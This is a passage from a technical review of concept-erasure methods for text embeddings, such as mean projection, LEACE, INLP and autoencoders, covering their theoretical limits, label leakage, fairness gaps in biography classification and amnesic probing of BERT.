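These figures are somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the best round for each limit by its results on the test texts, but a user would have to choose before seeing those results. The attacker was also of the same general type as the networks that guided the edit. The comparison with Obliviator is hard to interpret because Obliviator is within the 1-point limit in all 39 text settings in one table but in only 13 in another. MANCE takes about eight minutes on one modern graphics processor, while LEACE, which is a single projection, takes seconds.

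### Rebuilding the vector without its label

The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains an encoder to turn the original vector x into an edited vector z, and a decoder to reconstruct x from z and the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, z does not need to contain the concept information. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between z and the label. Minimizing the reconstruction error preserves the information that the decoder cannot get from the label, and minimizing the penalty removes the concept from z.

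After the edit, classifiers trained on BERT vectors of the biographies predicted gender with about 56 percent accuracy and profession with about 74 percent. With DeepSeek's vectors, the accuracies were about 57 and 76 percent.

The table compares several methods on BERT vectors. The figures for Obliviator and the autoencoder come from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, and the rest from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. The two papers trained different attackers, so small differences between their results mean little.

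| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| Mean projection, then LEOPARD, 250 dimensions | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| Mean projection, then LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Mean projection, then LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
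| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |
| Always guessing the most common class | 53.5% | 33.5% |

The autoencoder also has a theoretical guarantee. If the decoder reconstructs every vector perfectly and z is exactly independent of the concept, then no classifier can recover the concept from z, and no other independent z computed from x contains more information about x. The proof assumes that x combines the concept with other content that is statistically independent of it. This assumption fails for the biographies, because profession is part of that other content and is correlated with gender. Training on a finite sample also doesn't guarantee perfect reconstruction or exact independence. The evidence that the method works on real texts therefore comes from the attacks, as it does for Obliviator and MANCE.

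### The limits of perfect erasure

How much information can survive if nothing about the concept does? Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, answer this with entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Choosing among four equally likely vectors takes 2 bits, for example. Let H(x | concept) be the uncertainty that remains about the original vector x once the concept is known. If the edited vector z contains no information about the concept, then

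information that z contains about x ≤ H(x | concept).

This follows from splitting the information that z contains about x and the concept together into two parts. The first is the information z contains about the concept, which is zero by assumption. The second is the information z contains about x when the concept is already known, which cannot exceed the uncertainty about x that remains given the concept.

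The four points from the earlier examples reach this limit. They are equally likely, so identifying one takes 2 bits, and the class accounts for 1 of them. After mean projection, both classes consist of the points (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the projected points keep the other bit and contain no information about the class.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume a finite set of vectors, each occurring in only one class. When the classes have the same list of probabilities, in any order, they construct edits that reach the limit by pairing each vector in one class with an equally likely vector in the other and giving both the same output. If the lists differ, perfect erasure is still possible, but the edit has to assign some outputs at random and loses more information.

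Preserving information in this sense can still make profession much harder to predict. In the earlier dataset of nurses and surgeons, which has equal numbers of women and men, a woman is a nurse with probability 0.8 and a surgeon with probability 0.2, while for men the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. If each of the four groups has a single vector, the closest match pairs female nurses with male surgeons. Matching the women to the men's probabilities this way preserves 0.66 bits out of a maximum of 0.80, but profession accuracy falls to 55 percent, the same as calling everyone a nurse. Pairing nurses with nurses instead preserves only 0.50 bits but allows 75 percent accuracy.

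If an edit makes the vectors independent of gender, a classifier that uses them can be at most 75 percent accurate here. It must label the same share q of women and of men as nurses, so it is wrong about at least |0.8 − q| of the women and |q − 0.3| of the men. These two shares add up to at least 0.5, so at least a quarter of all predictions are wrong.

This limit qualifies Akbari and colleagues' argument, based on the mild loss with DeepSeek, that the trade-off between removal and task accuracy reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a real-world link. Better vectors can reduce the loss, but when the concept and the task label are correlated in the population, part of the loss comes from that correlation and remains whichever model computes the vectors.

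Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also tested their edit on GloVe vectors and on OpenAI's embeddings of online comments. It left less concept information than FaRM and KRaM, and the edited vectors were about as useful. But real vectors rarely repeat, so the researchers had to estimate the probabilities from a sample. The theoretical guarantee holds only if those estimates are exact.

### Labels encoded by the projection

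All these attacks exploit patterns in the original vectors that remain after the edit. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, studied a different source of leakage. It comes from computing a projection on a whole dataset and then applying it to the same data, for instance to publish the vectors without gender information.

Johansson's theorem concerns a nearest-mean classifier, which assigns a point to the class with the closer average. If we apply mean projection to the whole dataset, set one point aside, and compute the class averages from the remaining points, the classifier will misclassify that point unless it is equally close to both averages.

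To prove this, let c be the average that both classes share after the projection. Remove a point x from its class of n points, where n is at least 2. The average of the remaining points in that class is

c′ = (nc − x)/(n − 1) = c − (x − c)/(n − 1).

Removing x moves its class's average directly away from x, from c to c′. The distance from x to c′ is n/(n − 1) times the distance from x to c. The other class's average is still c, so x is closer to the wrong class's average unless x lies exactly at c, in which case the distances are equal.

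The four projected points are a small example of this. Each class contains (0, 1) and (0, −1), so both averages are (0, 0). If we set aside the plus point at (0, 1), the plus average becomes (0, −1), which is a distance of 2 from that point. The minus average is still (0, 0), at a distance of 1, so the classifier chooses minus. It gets the other three points wrong in the same way, so its accuracy is zero.

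A classifier that is always wrong about a two-valued label is as informative as one that is always right, because its answers can be reversed. Someone who knows every label except one can recover the last label this way. Johansson never observed a tie, and every such test of mean projection gave an accuracy of exactly 0. If the edited vectors had been independent of the labels, accuracy would have been about 50% with classes of equal size.

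### Recovering labels from random data

Attackers may not need any labels if the vectors have many dimensions. Take four points in four dimensions, each with a single coordinate equal to 1 and the others 0. Every pair is equally far apart, with a squared distance of 2, so nothing in their positions suggests how to group them. Now label the first two plus and the last two minus. The mean difference is (½, ½, −½, −½), and mean projection turns the points into

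- plus: (¾, −¼, ¼, ¼) and (−¼, ¾, ¼, ¼);
- minus: (¼, ¼, ¾, −¼) and (¼, ¼, −¼, ¾).

Points with the same label are still at a squared distance of 2, but points with different labels are now at a squared distance of 1. Each point's nearest neighbours are therefore the two points of the opposite class. Mean projection has encoded an arbitrary labelling in the positions of the points, and anyone can recover the two groups from the distances.

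If the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are texts, an attacker can usually work out which texts belong to the same class. Mean projection makes the average vectors of the two classes equal, so subtracting one from the other gives zero. This difference is a weighted sum of the edited vectors, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other. If the original vectors were linearly independent, it is the only weighted sum that equals zero, apart from its multiples. An attacker can therefore find the weights by solving a system of linear equations, then group the texts by sign. When there are many more texts than dimensions, many different weighted sums equal zero, so the labels are harder to identify.

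Johansson's experiments used INLP, so they show that the problem extends beyond mean projection. The real data were reviews labelled positive or negative, represented by either weighted word counts or BERT vectors. Johansson also generated random vectors with unrelated labels. A few trials with RLACE suggested the same, but the theorem covers only mean projection.

Johansson divided each edited dataset of reviews into 32 parts and predicted the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others. After a few rounds of INLP, accuracy fell far below the 50 percent expected by chance. With word counts, it dropped to zero almost at once. The drop took more rounds with BERT vectors, especially in larger datasets.

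If vectors and labels were unrelated, about half of all nearest neighbours would have the opposite label. After INLP, the share was clearly higher, and it was highest when there were far more dimensions than texts.

Johansson used anti-clustering to reconstruct the labels. Ordinary clustering groups similar points, while anti-clustering forms groups whose members are as different from each other as possible. It often recovered the original two classes perfectly when there were many more dimensions than texts, and it worked even with the random vectors.

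### Why group comparisons miss this

A common way to check a removal is to compare the two classes as groups, for instance by their averages or by MMD. Johansson calculated the MMD between positive and negative reviews after each round of INLP. It fell steadily, normally a sign that the removal is working, even as the labels became easier to infer from the edited dataset.

Group comparisons miss the leakage because it lies in how each point relates to the others. In the theorem, the class averages are exactly equal, so comparing them shows no difference. But because they are equal, setting aside any point moves the average of the remaining points in its class away from it. Accuracy far below chance is therefore a warning sign of leakage rather than evidence of especially thorough removal.

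### Fitting the projection on separate texts

The remedy is to divide the labelled texts in two, compute the projection from one part, and analyse or publish only the other. The labels in the second part then don't affect the choice of direction, so the projection can't encode them. A classifier trained and tested on the second part may still do slightly better than chance, because the class averages there will not match exactly. That result measures what the projection failed to remove.

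Some uses don't require the split. Johansson considers the effect largely harmless if someone only wants to train a model on the edited vectors and keep it from relying on the concept. The effect matters more when the dataset itself is the product, or when a statistical analysis assumes that the texts are independent of each other. For example, studies that estimate cause and effect from texts often use predicted probabilities or similarities between vectors, and INLP distorted both.

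Splitting the data also leaves fewer texts for estimating the class averages. In Jin and colleagues' simulation with 1,024 dimensions, a projection based on only 100 examples missed its target badly. Splitting doesn't reduce nonlinear leakage either, because a pattern like the one with ±1 and ±3 is present in new texts too.

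## What the scores of a retrained classifier show

Removing gender from a set of vectors can affect how well they work for a task such as predicting a person's profession. The usual test is to train a new classifier on the edited vectors and compare its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the original ones. Accuracy can drop for several reasons, some of which are not faults of the edit.

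### Why accuracy can fall

The earlier dataset has equal numbers of women and men, and 80 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men are nurses, while the rest are surgeons. Suppose that 60 percent of the biographies in each group make the profession clear, and that the others contain no clue except gender. A classifier that guesses "nurse" for the unclear biographies of women and "surgeon" for those of men is right 90 percent of the time. If it can't use gender and splits its guesses for the unclear biographies evenly at random, its accuracy falls to 80 percent.

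The edit has done no damage here, since the classifier still gets every clear biography right. On a test set where half of each gender are nurses, the original and retrained classifiers both score 80 percent, but the retrained one gets 80 percent of male nurses and female surgeons right, up from 60 percent.

Other causes can produce the same drop, and several can act at once:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it |
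|---|---|
| The test set rewards a correlation between the concept and the task | Accuracy holds up on a test set without the correlation |
| The task depends on the concept itself, as in telling waiters from waitresses | Changing only the concept in a text changes the correct answer |
| The edit removed other information that the task needs | Accuracy also falls when the classifier is trained and tested on women only, or on men only |
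| The training set is small for the number of dimensions | The drop shrinks as the training set grows |
| A frozen classifier no longer matches the vectors | Refitting the classifier restores its accuracy |

Testing only on women works because gender is the same for all of them, so it can't help a classifier choose between their professions.

Experiments with INLP suggest how two of these causes can combine. In a 2020 paper, Ravfogel and colleagues removed information about the writer's race from representations of tweets, using African-American English as a proxy for race, and then predicted whether the tweets were happy or sad. They varied the share of happy tweets that were in African-American English and gave the sad tweets the opposite mix.

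| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Accuracy before INLP | Accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% |
| 60% | 78% | 74% |
| 70% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 84% | 67% |

Accuracy before the edit rises with the correlation, presumably because the test tweets had the same mix as the training tweets. A classifier that ignored dialect but judged sentiment as well as in the balanced condition would score about 75 percent in every row. In the last row, losing dialect as a shortcut would therefore explain about 9 points of the 17-point drop. The other 8 points suggest that INLP also removed information about sentiment. This division is rough because it assumes that the tweets in each condition were equally hard to classify.

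### A drop without any loss of information

Accuracy can fall even if the concept adds no information and the edit leaves everything else intact. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this for linear models with fewer training examples than features. Suppose the correct answer is 2a + 2b, and a third feature, s = a + 2b, repeats information from a and b. The only training example has a = 1 and b = 0, so s is 1 and the answer is 2.

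Many sets of weights fit this example, and training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, the model puts a weight of 2 on a and 0 on b. With s, it puts a weight of 1 on a and 1 on s, which amounts to 2a + 2b. Adding the redundant feature therefore gives b the correct overall weight, even though b never varied in training. If s were a − 2b, the same weights would amount to 2a − 2b, and the model would do better without s.

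The effect can also differ between groups. If the correct answer is 2a + 2b + 2c and s is a + 2b − 2c, removing s increases the error for people who differ mainly in b and reduces it for people who differ mainly in c. In Khani and Liang's experiments with images and online comments, average accuracy fell, but the change for each group ranged from a 7 percent decrease to a 30 percent increase.

This explanation matters for small labelled datasets. It probably accounts for little in the biography experiments, where a linear classifier is trained on more than 250,000 texts, each represented by 768 numbers.

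### Equal predictions after refitting

Mean projection and LEACE delete the same direction, so both leave the same information for a refitted classifier. Holstege and colleagues prove that its prediction for each text is also the same after either edit. Their theorem covers any two projections with the same kernel and any classifier that uses only a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, provided that training does not penalise large weights and the loss has a single minimum.

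The proof has three steps:

1. If the first projection sends two vectors to the same point, their difference lies in the kernel. The second projection has the same kernel, so it also sends them to a single point. A reversible linear map therefore turns the outputs of one projection into those of the other.
2. For any weights on the first set of outputs, this map gives weights on the second set that produce the same score for every text.
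3. Both training problems therefore offer the same choice of scores, with the same losses. Since only one choice has the lowest loss, training finds the same scores in both.

The four-point example shows this. The points are (2, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (−2, −1). Suppose the task label is 1 for the two points with a positive second coordinate and −1 for the others. Mean projection turns each point (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), and a least-squares classifier fitted to the results has weights (0, 1). LEACE turns each point into (x₂, x₂), and the fitted weights are (½, ½), so the prediction is x₂ in both cases.

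A penalty on large weights breaks the equality. Suppose training minimises the average squared error plus the sum of the squared weights. After mean projection, the best weights are (0, ½), which predict 0.5x₂. After LEACE, they are (⅓, ⅓), which predict about 0.67x₂. LEACE spreads the task signal over two coordinates, so smaller weights are enough to produce a given prediction. Both classifiers still get all four points right, but on a larger dataset such differences can change the decision for borderline texts.

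The loss may also not have a single minimum. If a flat border separates the professions perfectly, the logistic regression loss has no minimum, because larger weights always reduce it. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, many classifiers may fit the training texts equally well.

### Frozen classifiers

The choice between mean projection and LEACE matters most for a frozen classifier. Suppose that a classifier trained before the edit computes the score x₁ + x₂. Its score becomes x₂ after mean projection and 2x₂ after LEACE:

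| Original point | Score before the edit | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (−2, −1) | −3 | −1 | −2 |

If the classifier accepts every point with a score above 1.5, it accepts one point before the edit, none after mean projection and two after LEACE. The average squared change in the score is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE. LEACE never does worse on this measure, whatever the frozen weights are, because it minimizes the change in every weighted sum of coordinates. However, a smaller average change doesn't guarantee more correct decisions.

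Holstege and colleagues compared SAL (which here equals mean projection), LEACE, and their own task-preserving method, SPLICE, on BERT vectors of biographies from all 28 professions. The table shows the true-positive-rate gap, which is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of women's and men's biographies that the classifier identifies correctly.

| Edit | Accuracy, frozen | Gap, frozen | Accuracy, refitted | Gap, refitted |
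|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.31% | 14.20 | 81.55% | 14.24 |
| SAL (mean projection) | 78.35% | 13.26 | 81.47% | 12.90 |
| LEACE | 81.07% | 12.12 | 81.62% | 13.13 |
| SPLICE | 81.11% | 12.36 | 81.64% | 13.27 |

With a frozen last layer, mean projection lowered accuracy by about 3 points, while LEACE hardly lowered it. Refitting the layer removed this difference, even with a penalty on large weights. Most of the loss after mean projection therefore came from a mismatch between the classifier and the vectors, and the information about professions was still there.

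Another remedy is to train the classifier with the projection already in place. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a component that can be part of a network during training, partly because the original last layer doesn't suit a projection added afterwards. The component first computes many nonlinear functions of each vector. In its simplest version, it then applies mean projection to their values instead of the vector's coordinates.

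### Tests without the old correlation

If the test set has the same correlation as the training set, a lower score could come from losing either a shortcut or task information. Holstege and colleagues therefore varied the correlation in the training set and removed it from the test set.

Their first task was to tell biographies of professors from other biographies after removing gender. The training sets had 75,000 biographies and the test set had 25,000. In the most unbalanced training set, 90 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women were professors, while in the test set half of each were. They trained BERT further on the task, edited its final vectors, and then refitted the last layer with a penalty on large weights.

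The second task was to detect toxic texts in English, German and French after removing information about language. This dataset was much smaller, with 3,334 training texts and 800 test texts. At the strongest correlation, 1,500 of the 1,666 English training texts were toxic, compared with 166 of the 1,666 German and French ones.

The researchers also measured *worst-group accuracy*. They grouped the test texts by both task label and concept label, for instance into male professors, female professors, other men and other women, and reported the lowest accuracy in any group. In the example of the nurses and surgeons, the classifier that guesses from gender has a worst-group accuracy of 60 percent, and the one that guesses blindly has 80 percent. The classifier that uses gender has the higher average accuracy on the original mix, but its worst-group accuracy is lower because of its errors on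 male nurses and female surgeons.

On both tasks, SPLICE did better than SAL and LEACE on both measures as the correlation grew. SAL and LEACE did worse because they reduced the vectors' covariance with the label the classifier predicts. At the strongest correlation between gender and being a professor, SAL left only 0.1 percent of the squared length of the vectors' covariance with profession, and LEACE left 7 percent. To keep the average scores of professors and others as far apart as before, a classifier would need weights about 30 times as large after SAL and 4 times as large after LEACE, and the penalty discourages such large weights.

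SPLICE therefore made the remaining information easier to use under a penalty but did not preserve more of it. In a further test on the professor biographies, its advantage disappeared when the penalty was very weak, as the researchers' theorem predicts. A user who refits the last layer should try weaker penalties before concluding that mean projection has destroyed the task signal.

### The true-positive-rate gap

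Fairness studies often test whether a classifier recognises members of a profession equally well regardless of gender. The true-positive-rate gap for a profession is the share of its women whom the classifier identifies correctly minus the same share for its men.

Researchers summarise the gaps across many professions by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Squaring stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out. For example, gaps of 0.1 and −0.3 give a summary of about 0.22.

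Removing gender from the dataset as a whole is a poor way to close these gaps when gender and profession are correlated. Suppose an edit leads a classifier to label half of the women and half of the men as nurses. Of 100 women, 80 are nurses, so the classifier can identify at most 50 of the 80, or 62.5 percent. Of 100 men, 30 are nurses, and it can identify all of them. More generally, a classifier that labels equal shares of women and men as nurses can have zero gaps for both professions only if it labels surgeons as nurses as often as it does actual nurses, which makes its labels useless.

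The alternative is to remove gender within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues did this with INLP by training each gender classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession. Haghighatkhah and colleagues did it with mean projection by computing a separate difference between the women's and men's averages for each of the 28 occupations. Their biography results therefore come from removing 28 directions rather than the usual one, and this version no longer guarantees linear guardedness over the whole dataset.

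The researchers represented 393,423 biographies as word counts, averages of static FastText word vectors, and BERT vectors. For INLP, they trained 100 classifiers on the word counts, 150 on the FastText averages and 300 on the BERT vectors. Each cell below gives the accuracy of predicting the occupation, followed by the summary gap.

| Vectors | Unedited | Mean projection | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
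| Word counts | 77.6%, 0.182 | 76.7%, 0.001 | 77.1%, 0.111 |
| FastText | 77.9%, 0.172 | 75.6%, 0.092 | 73.6%, 0.103 |
| BERT | 74.7%, 0.153 | 75.2%, 0.087 | 74.7%, 0.065 |

For BERT, the paper reports that the gap fell by 52.2 percent with mean projection and 64.3 percent with INLP. These percentages mistakenly use 0.182, the gap for word counts, as the starting point. Measured from BERT's own gap of 0.153, the reductions are about 43 and 58 percent. The FastText percentages contain the same error, and the correct figures are about 47 percent for mean projection and 40 percent for INLP.

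The gap of 0.001 for word counts is hard to believe because it would require the gap in every occupation to be smaller than 0.0053. The test set contains only about 350 rappers, so one more correct prediction in the smaller gender group would change the gap for rappers by more than 0.0053.

The effect on accuracy is also uncertain. In the table, mean projection appears to have slightly improved accuracy with BERT. But in the 2020 paper, Ravfogel and colleagues reported 80.9 percent for unedited BERT vectors on the same task, and 75.2 percent after INLP. If 80.9 percent is the right baseline, mean projection lowered accuracy by almost 6 points. The reason for the different baselines is unclear.

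The gaps also became less stereotyped. Before the edit, the classifier tended to favour women in occupations with many women. For BERT, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.852 to 0.395 with mean projection and to 0.353 with INLP. Mean projection achieved much of INLP's effect while removing far fewer directions, but INLP reduced bias further on BERT vectors.

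There is less evidence that removing a single direction would work as well. When Holstege and colleagues removed one overall gender direction and refitted the classifier on all 28 professions, the gap fell only from 14.24 to 12.90 points. Their BERT vectors were trained differently, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but an edit that doesn't account for gender differences within professions would probably have a small effect.

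### Recovering the concept from predicted labels

A classifier's predictions can themselves reveal the concept. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues show that this risk depends on how many labels the classifier can choose from.

With two labels, the prediction depends only on which side of a flat boundary a vector is on. Anyone who infers gender from that prediction is in effect using a linear classifier for gender. If no linear classifier can identify gender accurately, the predictions can't reveal it either. The researchers prove a version of this for classifiers whose probabilities take only two values.

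With four labels, the argument fails. Take the earlier example with one concept class at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where mean projection has nothing to delete. Now give a classifier four labels with these weights:

- label 1: (1, 1);
- label 2: (−1, 1);
- label 3: (−1, −1);
- label 4: (1, −1).

The point (1, 1) gets scores of 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the classifier chooses label 1. Each of the other points also gets its own label. Labels 1 and 3 always belong to the first concept class and labels 2 and 4 to the second, so anyone who sees the labels can recover the concept perfectly. This is possible even though each score is linear and has the same average in both classes, because choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step.

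This weakens the original argument for INLP, which was that a linear last layer can't use a concept that no linear classifier can find.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the idea on BERT vectors of biographies after removing gender with RLACE. For 15 pairs of professions, the predictions of ordinary two-way classifiers revealed little about gender. They then trained classifiers to choose whatever labels would best reveal gender. With two labels, these classifiers recovered some gender information, so RLACE had not removed it perfectly. With four to eight labels, they recovered almost all of it.

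Those labels were not professions, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary profession classifier leaks this much. It also did not test mean projection, although the four-label example applies to any linear edit that leaves such a pattern in place. Accurate predictions will always leak some information about gender, because true professions also reveal it. It is therefore useful to check whether the predicted professions reveal more about gender than the true ones do.

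### Fairness scores without concept labels

Mean projection needs concept labels to compute its averages, and many organisations don't have them. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses people's descriptions of themselves on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Its method, H-SAL, turns each description into a vector and finds the directions in which the vectors of people's answers vary most closely with the vectors of their descriptions. It then deletes the leading 50 directions. The task is to predict whether other users rated an answer as helpful, and guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

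The researchers averaged results over BERT and two larger language models. For several groups, their gap is twice the standard deviation of the true-positive rates, which for two groups equals the ordinary difference. H-SAL worked well for country on Stack Overflow, the programming site:

| Edit | Accuracy | Gap between countries, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 11.5 |
| 50 random directions | 67.0% | 10.8 |
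| SAL, with country labels | 66.8% | 3.4 |
| H-SAL, without country labels | 65.1% | 2.0 |

The random deletions barely changed the gap, so losing dimensions does not explain the improvement. But H-SAL deleted more directions than SAL and lost more accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show that self-descriptions are better than labels.

The results for gender were much weaker. On SuperUser, a site about computers, the gap fell from 11.6 points to 10.4 with H-SAL and to 10.7 with random directions. SAL with gender labels left it at 11.6. This may not be a fair test of mean projection, because the published formula for SAL doesn't centre the vectors, and SAL is equivalent to mean projection only when the vectors are centred.

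On Stack Overflow, the gender gap was only 0.3 points before any edit and rose to 1.5 with H-SAL. But accuracy before the edit was just 56.7 percent, and a classifier that guesses at random has no gap, so a small gap is a good result only if the classifier is also accurate. Measuring the gap requires gender labels for the test set, even when the method removes gender without using labels.

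## What removal inside a language model shows about its behaviour

When a vector inside a language model is edited, the later layers are not retrained, so they cannot adapt to the edit as a retrained classifier can. Elazar and colleagues use this to study the model itself. Their method, amnesic probing, deletes a concept from the model's internal vectors and measures how its predictions change. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the method assumes that a probe can detect the concept in the vectors and that the edit removes it without other damage.

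### The argument and its premises

The inference from worse predictions to use of the concept has four premises, and each of them can fail.

| Premise | Objection | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The vectors contained the concept | The probe may have learned the labels by itself | Compare a simple probe with guessing and with random labels |
| The edit removed it | Another direction may still contain it, or later layers may rebuild it | Train new probes on the edited vectors and on later layers |
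| The edit removed nothing else that matters | Any deletion can do damage, and correlated information is lost too | Delete random directions; give the labels back |
| The model's predictions changed because of the loss | A broken model also changes its predictions | Check which predictions changed, and how |

It is easy to confirm that a model's vectors contain a piece of information, but this reveals little about whether the model uses it. A linear probe could tell from BERT's vectors whether a word begins a phrase with 85.1 percent accuracy, compared with 59.3 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Yet when Elazar and colleagues deleted this information with INLP, BERT's accuracy at predicting words rose slightly, from 94.00 to 94.21 percent. Across six grammatical properties, probe accuracy and the effect of deletion had a rank correlation of only about 0.09.

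### Testing whether the concept is gone

Many researchers try to remove information by deleting only the single direction that a probe uses to read it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested this shortcut in models that track a running state, such as the number of open brackets. New probes trained after the deletion were as accurate as the original ones, so the information was still present. The test therefore could not show whether the model needed the information, even when its performance dropped sharply.

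A two-coordinate example illustrates Jiang's explanation. Suppose a vector is (y, y), where the label y is 1 or −1, and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). A model that uses only the first coordinate now fails even though the label is still in the vector, while a model that uses only the second is unaffected even though it depends on the label. Mean projection correctly removes the label from both coordinates. The class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so it deletes the diagonal direction between them and moves every point to (0, 0).

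A linear probe trained after the removal is a reasonable test at the last layer, where little computation remains. In the middle of the network, many nonlinear layers follow, and they may use patterns that the probe misses.

A vector can also contain no information about a concept without being one that the model treats as neutral. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) studied sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT must choose between "locks" and "lock". They removed information about whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, and checked the result with separate probes trained on unedited vectors. Their completeness score is 1 if such a probe gives singular and plural equal probabilities, and 0 if it is certain of one of them. INLP scored 0.33 and RLACE 0.30. A related method that pushes the vector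 to the opposite value instead of deleting the value scored 1.00.

Canby and colleagues suggest that the low scores come from deletion itself. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the probes had not been trained on anything like the edited vectors. Retraining the probes would remove this problem, but the rest of BERT is not retrained either, and it may react just as unpredictably. They did not test mean projection, which also produces vectors of this kind.

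### Removing grammar from BERT

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran the full amnesic procedure with mean projection, LEACE and INLP. They removed three properties from BERT's vectors, one at a time: dependency labels (41 labels for relations such as subject and object), fine part-of-speech tags (45 tags that distinguish, for example, singular from plural nouns) and coarse part-of-speech tags (12 tags such as noun and verb). After mean projection, a new linear probe predicted the three properties with 14.3, 16.7 and 24.1 percent accuracy, respectively. Always guessing the most common label gives 11.4, 13.2 and 31.8 percent, so very little linear information remained.

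The table shows how often BERT then predicted the right word. The unedited score is so high because the input here included the word itself. Each control deletes the same number of directions as the method above it, but chosen at random.

| Edit | Dependency labels | Fine tags | Coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.12% | 94.12% | 94.12% |
| Mean projection | 79.49% | 65.39% | 86.87% |
| Random control | 93.98% | 93.85% | 94.05% |
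| LEACE | 86.82% | 70.96% | 90.18% |
| Random control | 93.71% | 94.01% | 93.95% |
| INLP | 8.74% | 14.60% | 72.95% |
| Random control | 4.67% | 4.86% | 90.21% |

Removing the fine tags with mean projection lowered accuracy by almost 29 percentage points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 0.3. The same pattern holds for the other two properties, and also when BERT has to predict a hidden word from its context, which is closer to its training task. On this task, accuracy fell from 56.98 percent to 34.20 percent after mean projection removed the fine tags, but only to 56.69 percent after the random control. These figures come from single runs, but the gaps are far too large for that to matter much.

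It is clearer that accuracy drops than by how much. Mean projection and LEACE remove the same linear information, but for dependency labels mean projection lowered accuracy by 14.6 points and LEACE by 7.3. About half of the drop after mean projection therefore seems to come from where it puts the vectors, which a frozen output layer can't correct for. For the fine tags, the share is about a fifth. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first because it is simpler, and adding LEACE if the controls raise doubts. But LEACE seems the better default for measuring how much a model relies on a concept.

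### Why INLP failed the random control

For two of the three properties, random deletion did more harm than INLP, so the test gives no evidence that the loss of grammar caused the damage. The reason is that INLP deleted so many directions. For the fine tags, it deleted one direction per tag in each of 17 rounds, a total of 765 in a space of 768 dimensions.

Random directions almost never overlap completely, so removing 765 of them leaves only three dimensions. INLP's directions overlap a great deal. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that INLP reduced the rank of the vectors, which is the number of independent dimensions they occupy, from 739 to 122. The control therefore removed far more than the method it was meant to match. For the dependency labels, it deleted 779 directions, more than the space has dimensions, so every vector became zero. BERT then presumably gave the same answer for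 every word, which would explain the 4.67 percent.

The result also depends on when INLP stops. Elazar and colleagues' original experiment needed only 585 directions for the fine tags. INLP reduced accuracy to 12.31 percent, while the random control reduced it to 56.47 percent, so the control supported the conclusion that BERT uses the tags. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the different number of rounds mainly to random factors such as the starting weights. Mean projection doesn't vary in this way because the number of classes fixes the number of directions.

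### Equal numbers of directions, unequal amounts of vector

The random control can remove much less of the vector than the deletion it is compared with, even when both delete the same number of directions. This problem affects mean projection too. Language models' vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, and a direction chosen because it separates two groups is likely to be one of the high-variance ones. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a learned direction accounted for 1.63 to 4.82 percent of the variance, depending on the representation, while random directions averaged between 0.049 and 0.259 percent.

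The similarities that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report between original and edited vectors make it possible to estimate the difference. An orthogonal projection shortens a vector by a factor equal to the cosine of the angle between the original and the result, so one minus the squared cosine is the share of its squared length that the edit deletes. Applying this to the average cosines gives these approximate shares:

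| Deletion | Directions | Average cosine | Squared length deleted | Word prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection, dependency labels | 41 | 0.83 | 31% | 79.49% |
| Mean projection, fine tags | 45 | 0.80 | 36% | 65.39% |
| Mean projection, coarse tags | 12 | 0.91 | 17% | 86.87% |
| Random | 45 | 0.96 | 8% | 93.85% |
| Random | 240 | 0.83 | 31% | 90.21% |

For the fine tags, mean projection deleted more than four times as much of the squared length as its control did. The last row, the control for INLP on the coarse tags, gives a fairer comparison. Its 240 random directions removed about as much of the vectors as mean projection did for the dependency labels, and almost twice as much as it did for the coarse tags, but they did less harm than mean projection did in either case. Mean projection's effect therefore doesn't seem to depend only on how much it removes. This comparison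 is only a rough substitute for a proper control, because the loss is spread over many more directions and is measured by length from the origin instead of variance around the average.

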